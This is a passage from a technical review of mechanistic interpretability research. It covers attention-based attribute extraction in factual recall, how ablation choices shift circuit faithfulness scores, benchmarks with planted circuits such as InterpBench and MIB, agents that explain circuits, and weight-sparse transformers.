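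The omission is serious for attribute extraction because the selection account is about these attention patterns. Suppose a head would add 5 to the input of a feature that promotes "Apple" if it gave Beats Music its full attention. A prompt about the owner makes the head give Beats Music a weight of 0.6, so it adds 3.0. A prompt about the city would have reduced the weight to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.5. The relation is responsible for the difference of 2.5, but the graph attributes the whole 3.0 to features of Beats Music. Any influence of the relation that the graph does show must come by another route, such as promoting companies in general. A model that selects attributes through attention can therefore look additive in an attribution graph.

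Ameisen and colleagues point to the analysis of QK parts by Elhage and colleagues as a way to fill this gap. The attention score is a product of two vectors, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair. Leaving out error terms and normalisation, the score that position i gives to position j is

score_ij = Σ_s Σ_t a_s b_t (d_sᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_t)

where a_s and b_t are the activations of features at i and j, and d_s and d_t are their directions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of decomposition to explain attention scores.

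Such terms could help distinguish selection from addition. If a head attends to Beats Music because the prompt is about ownership, a large term should pair an "ownership" feature at the last position with a "company" feature at the subject. If the head attends to companies regardless of the relation, the large terms should involve features at the last position that do not depend on it. But with a hundred active features at each position, one score has 10,000 terms. Attention also depends on relative scores because of the softmax, so a large term matters only if it raises the subject's score relative to those of other tokens.

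Researchers outside Anthropic can now use attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular open-weights models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations replicated and extended the method. Replications that also freeze attention patterns can confirm that the graphs are reproducible, but they have the same limitation.

### How independent the support is

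Only attention moves information between positions, so any successful search for a recall circuit will find heads that carry information from the subject. Finding these mover heads therefore adds little to what we already know. Calling them extraction heads requires evidence about what they write. Yao and colleagues rely largely on the logit lens for this evidence, as Geva and colleagues did, so both studies are subject to its limits.

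Attribution graphs have the opposite bias. Their features come from MLP blocks, while attention heads appear only as part of the edges. If a head's OV weights contain the association between a company and its owner, the graph has an edge between two features but no node for the head. Beckmann (2026) notes in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that the value and output projections of attention heads can recall facts too, although he expects most recall to happen in MLP blocks. The graphs don't show how much recall happens in attention heads.

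The swap from Texas to California is the most independent result, because it comes from a different kind of model and graph and its effect was visible in the model's answer. It supports the idea that models combine a representation of the subject with a separate signal for the requested category, but it doesn't establish that an attention head selects the attribute. Testing that would require a circuit search with prompt pairs that keep the subject and change the relation, and none of the three studies of how heads contribute to recall circuits used such pairs.

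## How the choice of intervention changes the faithfulness score

Yao and colleagues replaced everything outside their recall circuits with zeros, whereas Ou and colleagues used paired prompts that differed only in the person. A circuit has to process the relation when the rest is set to zero, but not with the paired prompts, because those prompts share the relation. The two tests therefore measure its performance on different tasks.

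### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices:

| Choice | What the experimenter decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | What counts as a node | Heads and MLP blocks, a head's separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, features |
| Component | What to replace | A node's whole output, a single edge, an entire path from input to output |
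| Value | What to put in its place | Zeros, noise, an average, the activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | Where to replace it | At every position, or only at positions the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Which run to alter | Corrupted values in a clean run, clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | Which part of the graph to alter | The circuit, everything outside it |

The seven earlier studies compared include causal tracing and the hand-traced circuits for indirect objects, docstrings and years. No two made all six choices the same way.

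The result to expect from a good circuit depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. In a clean run, corrupting everything outside the circuit should preserve the answer, while corrupting the circuit should destroy it. In a corrupted run, inserting clean values into the circuit should restore the answer. This restoring test is more lenient than the preserving test, because a node with a clean value passes it along all its edges, including those outside the circuit. The original test of the docstring circuit was a restoring test.

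### How far the scores of published circuits moved

In the original test by Wang and colleagues, the circuit for indirect objects recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the test and obtained scores above 100 per cent and below 0. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score, and ablating at every token position lowered it. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant when edges were ablated. The variant closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with particular edges at particular positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent, which means that the circuit's logit difference in favour of "Mary" was typically larger than the full model's.

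Less obvious details also affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It also depended on whether the experimenter averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if the experimenter averages first, as Wang and colleagues did. If the experimenter divides first, the circuit scores 75 and 300 per cent on the two prompts, which average 187.5 per cent.

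The example also shows how an average can hide failures, since this circuit matches the model on neither prompt. For the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes are weak evidence about the circuit, because they probably come from prompts on which the full model scored the two names almost equally, so the calculation divides by almost zero. Outliers don't affect the range of the middle half, so its width is harder to dismiss.

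The docstring circuit's scores also depended on the method. With edge ablation, replacing the missing activations with averages gave much better scores than replacing them with activations from another prompt. Scores fell when the test kept only the token positions named in the original study, which suggests that the model does much of the computation for the task at other positions.

In the third case, which concerns factual recall, Miller and colleagues tested the circuit that Google DeepMind had described for athletes and their sports in Pythia-2.8B. When every component is mean-ablated, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing among three sports. When every component is resampled, it is never right, because each corrupted prompt names an athlete from another sport and so supplies evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent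 under resampling, but did far better under mean ablation. A recall circuit may therefore have to overcome evidence for another attribute, depending on which activations the experimenter inserts outside the circuit. This result doesn't refute the original study, which set out to find where the model looks up the sport, not to isolate a complete circuit.

### The ablation as part of the task

In a compiled transformer, we can work out exactly how the choice of intervention matters, because the model's program is known. One of the models that Conmy and colleagues used outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x's. The only information the model needs from the edge between its input and one attention head is the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the edge is dispensable, whereas setting the edge's value to zero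 removes the information and makes the edge essential.

Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resampling, which is one reason their search appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resampling requires as the reference, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly. They conclude that defining the best circuit for a set of prompts requires specifying the ablation. For indirect objects, they recommend ablating with zeros when researchers want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and with averages when researchers take that decision as given.

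*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) had earlier compared several of these options for patching nodes: noise with activations from a second prompt, single layers with several layers at once, and logit differences with probabilities. The comparison matters for the evidence on recall because causal tracing relies on noise and probabilities, and Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts span several layers. Noise, like zeros, can push a model far from its normal states. Zhang and Nanda recommend particular practices, but Miller and colleagues doubt that any one ablation is correct for every purpose.

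### Later layers that make up for a removed one

An ablation can understate a component's role because the rest of the network responds to its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, examined this on factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely token. The following hypothetical contributions to the logit of "Apple" show how both effects can hide a layer's importance:

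| Component | Intact model | Attention layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer under test | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Late MLP block | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Direct logit attribution shows that the layer contributes 3.0 in a normal run, but ablating it has a net effect of only 0.9, which is how much the model depends on it. The later attention layer makes up 1.5 of the difference, and the MLP block makes up the other 0.6 because it now has less to counteract. A search that discards components with small ablation effects could therefore discard the layer that extracts the attribute.

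McGrath and colleagues observed compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for backup behaviour, though Wang and colleagues had suspected it as a cause. McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating a layer typically affects only a few later layers, so an experimenter can look for the compensation in a small number of places.

Compensation can also inflate the score of a whole circuit. Suppose a circuit contains a backup head but omits the head it backs up. Ablating everything outside the circuit then activates the backup, and the circuit produces the right answer by a route the intact model barely uses.

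### Two inputs in zeros and ones

A test of a single component can mislead even if no other component compensates for the intervention, because the result also depends on how a later component combines its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of combination, which it calls gates. In the table, an input is 1 if it has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value. The other entries are the output of the component that receives the two inputs.

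| Gate | Both inputs 1 | One input 1, the other 0 | Both inputs 0 | Breaking one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 | No change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Output falls from 2 to 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising (breaking inputs) misses an OR gate, and denoising (restoring them) misses an AND gate. In either case, a greedy search finds only one of the two inputs and gradient estimates find neither, as with the redundant heads in Conmy and colleagues' tiny transformer.

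On one account of attribute extraction, the relation directs a head's attention to the subject. The head then works roughly like an AND gate, because it needs both the relation and the enriched vector at "Music". In a run with both corrupted, restoring only one would have little effect. On the other account, separate heads contribute the category and the subject's attributes. Their effects on the logits add up as in an ADDER gate, so restoring either should have a visible effect.

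To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues search in both directions and minimise

D(G(x), C(x | x̃)) + D(G(x̃), C(x̃ | x))

Here x and x̃ are the clean and corrupted prompts, G is the full model, and D measures the distance between two sets of predictions. In the run C(x | x̃), the circuit's edges carry clean values and all other edges carry corrupted ones. C(x̃ | x) is the reverse.

Suppose the circuit contains only one input of an OR gate. In C(x | x̃), that input is 1, so the output is 1, as in the full model. In C(x̃ | x), the included input is 0 but the omitted one is 1, so the output is still 1, whereas the full model outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt. The search must therefore include both inputs to remove this mismatch. If the circuit omits one input of an AND gate, the mismatch appears in C(x | x̃) instead.

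Chen and colleagues added the combined objective to ACDC, EAP and edge pruning and tested it on GPT-2 small with three tasks. At equal sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges, the new circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, while circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. Removing the new circuits from the model did more damage than removing the old ones, especially with EAP. This is evidence that the new circuits are more complete. However, some of the improvement is expected, because the second term of the objective rewards circuits whose corruption destroys the behaviour.

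The method assigns edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. On the indirect-object task, removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect, while removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

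These labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Other kinds of gate can also be mislabeled. For example, an exclusive-or gate outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1. Breaking one of two clean inputs changes its output, and so does restoring one of two corrupted inputs, so it would count as an ADDER under the same rule.

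### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

If the intervention changes a circuit's score, it may also change which of two circuits scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this in a study from October 2026. They compared only circuits of equal size, because larger circuits tend to preserve more behaviour, and computed two measures for each:

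- Faithfulness F is the negative KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. Outside the circuit, the researchers inserted activations from other prompts, averages or zeros.
- Held-out behaviour Q is the percentage of answers that match the full model's on 100 different prompts. Here they always inserted activations from other prompts, using three such donor prompts for each test prompt.

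Misranking means that F ranks the circuit with the lower Q above the other. Four of the fourteen tasks have published circuits in pretrained models: indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known mechanisms. On the greater-than task, Q counts any year that is a valid completion, even if it differs from the model's answer.

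In one experiment, the researchers edited known circuits without a search algorithm. They replaced some of each circuit's components, from a single one up to 75 per cent, with others chosen at random, then compared the results. In another, they ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits found by the same method. One method, Edge-SP, is a version of subnetwork probing that trains masks on edges. The table gives the percentage of pairs that F misranked for each choice of what the researchers inserted to compute it.

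| Circuits compared | Other prompts (%) | Averages (%) | Zeros (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect objects | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Found by EAP, four tasks | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG, four tasks | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC, four tasks | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP, four tasks | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent was measured on edited circuits. For greater-than circuits found by the search methods, the rate when activations were replaced with zeros was between 20 and 46 per cent, depending on the method. Changing the metric did not prevent misranking. With activations from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of all the discovered pairs on the four tasks, compared with 16.4 per cent for logit differences and 17.6 per cent for probability differences.

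Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. During a test, the components inside a circuit compute normally, but some of their inputs come from replaced signals. A circuit may therefore score well because it happens to work with those replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately.

### What the two measures disagree about

Q, like F, comes from a run with everything outside the circuit replaced, so it does not measure how the circuit behaves inside the intact model. When F also uses activations from other prompts, as Q does, the two measures apply the same kind of intervention and differ only in their prompts and in what they count. The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent therefore measure disagreement between two intervention scores.

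Such a disagreement doesn't always mean that F is wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 55 per cent and "John" 45 per cent. A circuit that reverses these probabilities has a KL divergence of only 0.02 but gives a different answer. A circuit that gives "Mary" 99 per cent and "John" 1 per cent gives the same answer as the model, with a divergence of 1.39. F ranks the first circuit higher and Q the second, although the first is arguably closer to the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently for this reason, and ask whether the difference matters much in practice.

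When discovered circuits were tested with activations from other prompts, the misranked ones usually differed little in Q. Across the four tasks with published circuits, the median gap in Q between misranked circuits was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three donors each yield 300 answers, so the median gap amounts to two answers. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, but its greater-than circuits averaged 99.7 per cent on Q, or about one wrong answer in 300. There is hardly any difference between circuits this similar for F to measure, and a different sample of prompts could easily reverse their order.

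The misrankings are more serious with zeros. Misranked pairs of edited greater-than circuits differed by 25.5 points on average. Of 30 circuits with half their edges swapped, 26 also scored higher on F than the published circuit. Circuits with that many swaps produced a valid year 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.7 per cent for the published circuit.

F and Q use different interventions, so on the view of Miller and colleagues they test circuits on different tasks, and resampling is not automatically the right choice. Still, it is hard to think of a sensible task that a half-random circuit would do better than the original. Zero ablation may disrupt all the circuits so badly that their ranking means little. This weakens the faithfulness evidence for the recall circuits that Yao and colleagues found with zero ablation, though Geng and colleagues did not test those circuits.

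To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a search, while the other 47 paired a discovered circuit with the task's known circuit. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and the wrong one scored higher on F on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Half of the pairs came from tests that used signals from other prompts, a quarter from tests that used averages and a quarter from tests that used zeros. The researchers then restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. They grouped these connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80 per cent down to 5 per cent. They counted a pair as repaired if the same selection reversed the ranking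 on both sets of prompts.

This repaired 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough, typically a single receiving component with 17 connections. The circuits had not changed, so the signals around them must have influenced which one scored better on F.

It is less clear that restoring the right context corrected the ranking. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, and success required only reversing F's ranking of two circuits. If their scores were close, many arbitrary changes might have reversed it. Checking the result on new prompts guards against selections that work only on the validation prompts, but not against this possibility. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues point out.

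They ran no matched random controls. One useful control would insert signals from unrelated prompts on the same connections. Another would restore intact signals for pairs that F had ranked correctly. If this also reversed many rankings, the 96 repairs would show that F is sensitive to context, but not that the intact context makes it more accurate.

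## Tests on models whose mechanism is known, and shared benchmarks

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how many edges it shared with circuits traced by hand. Those circuits are also hypotheses, so if the two disagree, either could be wrong. Faithfulness scores don't determine which is right, since they depend on the activation values the experimenter substitutes outside the circuit. To measure how often a search method is right, researchers need models whose circuits they know in advance, and the most reliable way to get such a model is to build it.

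### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues had designed around the operations a transformer can perform. The compiler turns an operation on each token separately into an MLP block, and an operation that selects positions and averages over them into an attention head.

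Their main example computes the proportion of letters so far that are x's, one of the compiled tasks on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. The program first marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportion of x's so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

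The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. The first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP block writes the mark, the second attention layer computes the average, and the last MLP block does nothing. Each variable in the program has its own direction in the stream, at right angles to all the others.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that compiled models are unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and their variables never share dimensions. Researchers who tune a search method on compiled models could draw the wrong conclusions, for instance that zeros are the best replacement for activations, as they were when ACDC searched compiled programs. Lindner and colleagues used a trained projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions,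 which removed unneeded variables and made less important ones overlap. But Gupta and colleagues point out that the compression leaves the structure unchanged, and components that consisted of zeros still consist of zeros.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues' InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a known circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. The networks have up to four heads per layer, more than their programs need, so some heads lie outside the circuit.

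The training method builds on interchange interventions. Suppose the network receives "x a c x", but the component assigned to the marks gets its activation from a run on "a x x x". The program would output 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 if given the second prompt's marks. Training penalizes the network when its output differs from this, so it learns to keep the marks in the assigned component.

This penalty alone doesn't stop nodes outside the circuit from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues consider a three-node network that has to compute 3x + 2, where only the first node is in the circuit. Suppose the first node computes 3x + 2, while the other two compute x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so the network passes every test that swaps only the first node's value. But swapping the second node's value for one from an input x′ changes the output to 3x + 2 + x′ − x, so a node outside the circuit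 affects the answer. Strict interchange intervention training addresses this by also swapping nodes outside the circuit and penalising any departure from the correct answer. A third penalty applies to wrong answers in ordinary runs.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of swap test perfectly on validation data. The models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. When the researchers set nodes to their average activation, only nodes in the circuit mattered, but when they set nodes to zero, some nodes outside it mattered too. This may be another sign that zero ablation is unreliable, or the planted circuit may not be quite the whole mechanism. The strict penalty allows outside components to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes.

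On these 16 models, ACDC recovered the known edges significantly better than subnetwork probing with masks on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen node-probing score about 74 per cent of the time. ACDC also did better than probing with masks on edges and EAP, which performed poorly. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

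EAP's weakness may come from how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. EAP relies on the gradient at a single point, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over several points. Natural models may not have such small gradients, in which case the benchmark underestimates how well EAP works in real use.

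Models with known mechanisms can also show how a method fails. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the tool behind attribution graphs on a toy model that computes Boolean functions. The transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that predicts the same behaviour. The attribution graph for Dallas and Austin contains a direct shortcut beside the route through Texas, and this shortcut could be partly an artefact of the same error. The error would tend to hide an intermediate step rather than invent one, so it gives no reason to doubt the Texas features.

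### Scoring a method over all circuit sizes

InterpBench's models are tiny, and each performs only one task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests methods on pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. The track uses GPT-2 small only for indirect object identification, because the model gets at most 10 per cent right on the other tasks.

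Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark returns to faithfulness, but it scores a method across many circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favour the right answer as strongly as possible, even more strongly than the full model does. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, and its best value is 0. If faithfulness is 0.6 over half the range and 1.4 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4. CPR is therefore a poor measure for anyone who wants the whole mechanism.

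The first column of the table shows how well each of six methods recovers the edges of a known circuit (1 is perfect), in a model trained, as in InterpBench, to use that circuit for indirect objects. The other columns give each method's CMD. Exact patching measures the effect of each edge separately. One version of EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, and the other blends the activations inside the model. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask.

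| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
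| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG with blended inputs the best method on average. EAP performs about as well on several tasks and better on two of the three Llama tasks in the table, despite its poor results on InterpBench.

A low CMD is easier to reach than it looks, because the integral gives every proportion of edges the same weight. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2 per cent of the edges or fewer, but matched the model perfectly from 5 per cent upwards, would score about 0.03. Whether a method can find circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, the size Hanna and colleagues were looking for, therefore affects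 CMD very little.

Exact patching has the most puzzling results. It is the best method on GPT-2 but far behind on Qwen, and on the planted circuit it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is so slow that they could run it on fewer prompts, and the separate effects of two edges may not predict the effect of removing both. The method's performance on GPT-2 would have been a bad guide to its performance on the planted circuit, and vice versa.

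Success on a planted mechanism is therefore reason to trust a method when it searches for similar mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any particular circuit the method later finds in GPT-2 or Llama is correct. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, since a method that fails on such simple models should not be trusted on large ones. Even that inference is doubtful if EAP failed on InterpBench because of unusually flat gradients.

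The gap is wider for factual recall, because InterpBench's programs do things like counting and sorting. The two recall models that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed would make a closer test. An MLP block selects the attribute in one model and attention heads select it in the other, but both models answer every question correctly. A method that could distinguish the two models from their activations would deserve more trust when used to determine which component selects "Apple".

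### Finding variables instead of edges

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find a named variable inside a vector. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task. A method then maps the network's vector to a set of features and chooses some of them to stand for one variable. The evaluation replaces those features with their values from another prompt and checks whether the network's answer changes as the causal model predicts.

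One of the tasks, from a dataset called RAVEL, concerns attributes of cities, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of". The variables are the city's continent, country and language. Replacing the features for the continent should change the answer about the continent but not the answer about the language. Half of the test prompts ask about the replaced attribute and half about another, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about half the time.

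The best baseline was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions in the vector to behave like the variable. At Llama's best layer, it was right for 83 per cent of interventions on continent, 64 per cent on country and 70 per cent on language. Replacing the whole vector was right for 62, 53 and 57 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain dimensions of the vector.

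The trained directions thus partly separate a city's attributes, and heads would need such a separation to extract one attribute without the others. But the interventions covered both the city's last token and the prompt's last token, so they don't show where the separation arises. The causal model also has a variable for the attribute the prompt asks about. This variable matters most for the dispute between selection and addition, but Mueller and colleagues give no results for it.

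Other variables were harder to find. For two-digit addition, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one. Results for Gemma were at chance, and results for Llama were only slightly better. The models may not add in this way, or they may represent the carry in a form that these methods can't detect.

### The 2025 shared task

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Nikankin's team scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how to select them. Because an edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others, they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved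 a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy construction with an optimisation over the whole circuit.

Compared with EAP-IG on blended inputs, the combined method improved CMD by 0.01 on three of nine combinations of task and model, left it unchanged on three, and worsened it by 0.01 on two. On the ninth, multiple choice with Llama, CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45 even though CPR improved from 1.05 to 1.22. CPR improved on seven of the nine combinations.

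Mondorf's team averaged the scores of several methods, including three versions of EAP and a trained mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect objects, while CMD stayed at 0.03. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 itself does, although an explanation of GPT-2 should reproduce its preference at the same strength. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. They did not compare how much computation the methods need, but think doing so would help researchers choose between them.

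In the variable track, a single team added non-linear functions to the training of distributed alignment search. On RAVEL with Llama, average accuracy across layers rose from 75 to 84 per cent for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. These gains are much larger than those in the circuit track. But Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't contain.

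### Asking agents what each part does

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out the roles of a circuit's components, which search algorithms leave to people. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, supplies 84 correct circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components in total (120 MLP blocks and 43 attention heads). The original program determines each component's role, so there is a right answer. The benchmark leaves out the circuit for indirect object identification because an agent might remember the published account.

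The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it by intervention, and revises the hypothesis if the test fails. It then assigns the component one of five roles, describes it in words, and infers what the whole circuit does. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. The last row of the table comes from a separate trial on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

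| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label (%) | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Quality of description (out of 100) | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Correct account of the task (%) | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without error (%) | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |
| Correct descriptions in Llama's circuit (out of 10) | 6 | 8 | 1 | – |

The role labels are the least demanding measure, since 72 of the 163 components share one label, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues found that the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Most failures came later, in tests that didn't address the hypothesis or in code that didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran.

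An agent can also describe a task correctly without examining the mechanism. For 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same material without the prescribed steps. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

Rankings on planted circuits can transfer poorly: Gemini gave the best descriptions on the benchmark but by far the worst on Llama's circuit. There, it often treated a component as a cause because the logit lens showed the answer in the component's output. Some of those components were redundant, and ablating them made little difference. The Llama result comes from one circuit with ten components, but human researchers could make the same mistake just as easily with attribute-extracting heads.

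### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model without planting a mechanism, but restrict it so that whatever it learns is small enough to check. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

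The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, and trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that performed well on each. They fixed nodes outside the circuit at their average activation. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. Each edge is a single weight, so these circuits are much finer-grained than graphs of heads and MLP blocks.

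One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, predicts whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to attend from the last position to the opening mark, and the second to copy the mark's type.

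Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Such a prediction is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the test does not alter the network.

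The pruning method is less reliable than these examples suggest. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on simple stories and then tested the method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The original model has no reason to contain a circuit for this task, so pruning should have found none, but it found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

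In the circuit for "he" and "she", the original model's head attends strongly to the name, but after pruning it attends to every token equally. The pruned circuit still reaches the right answer because the value nodes it kept respond almost only to names. A study of how attention selects an attribute would be seriously wrong if it took the pruned circuit's attention pattern to be the original model's.

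Drori replaced missing activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the pruning, not the sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models.

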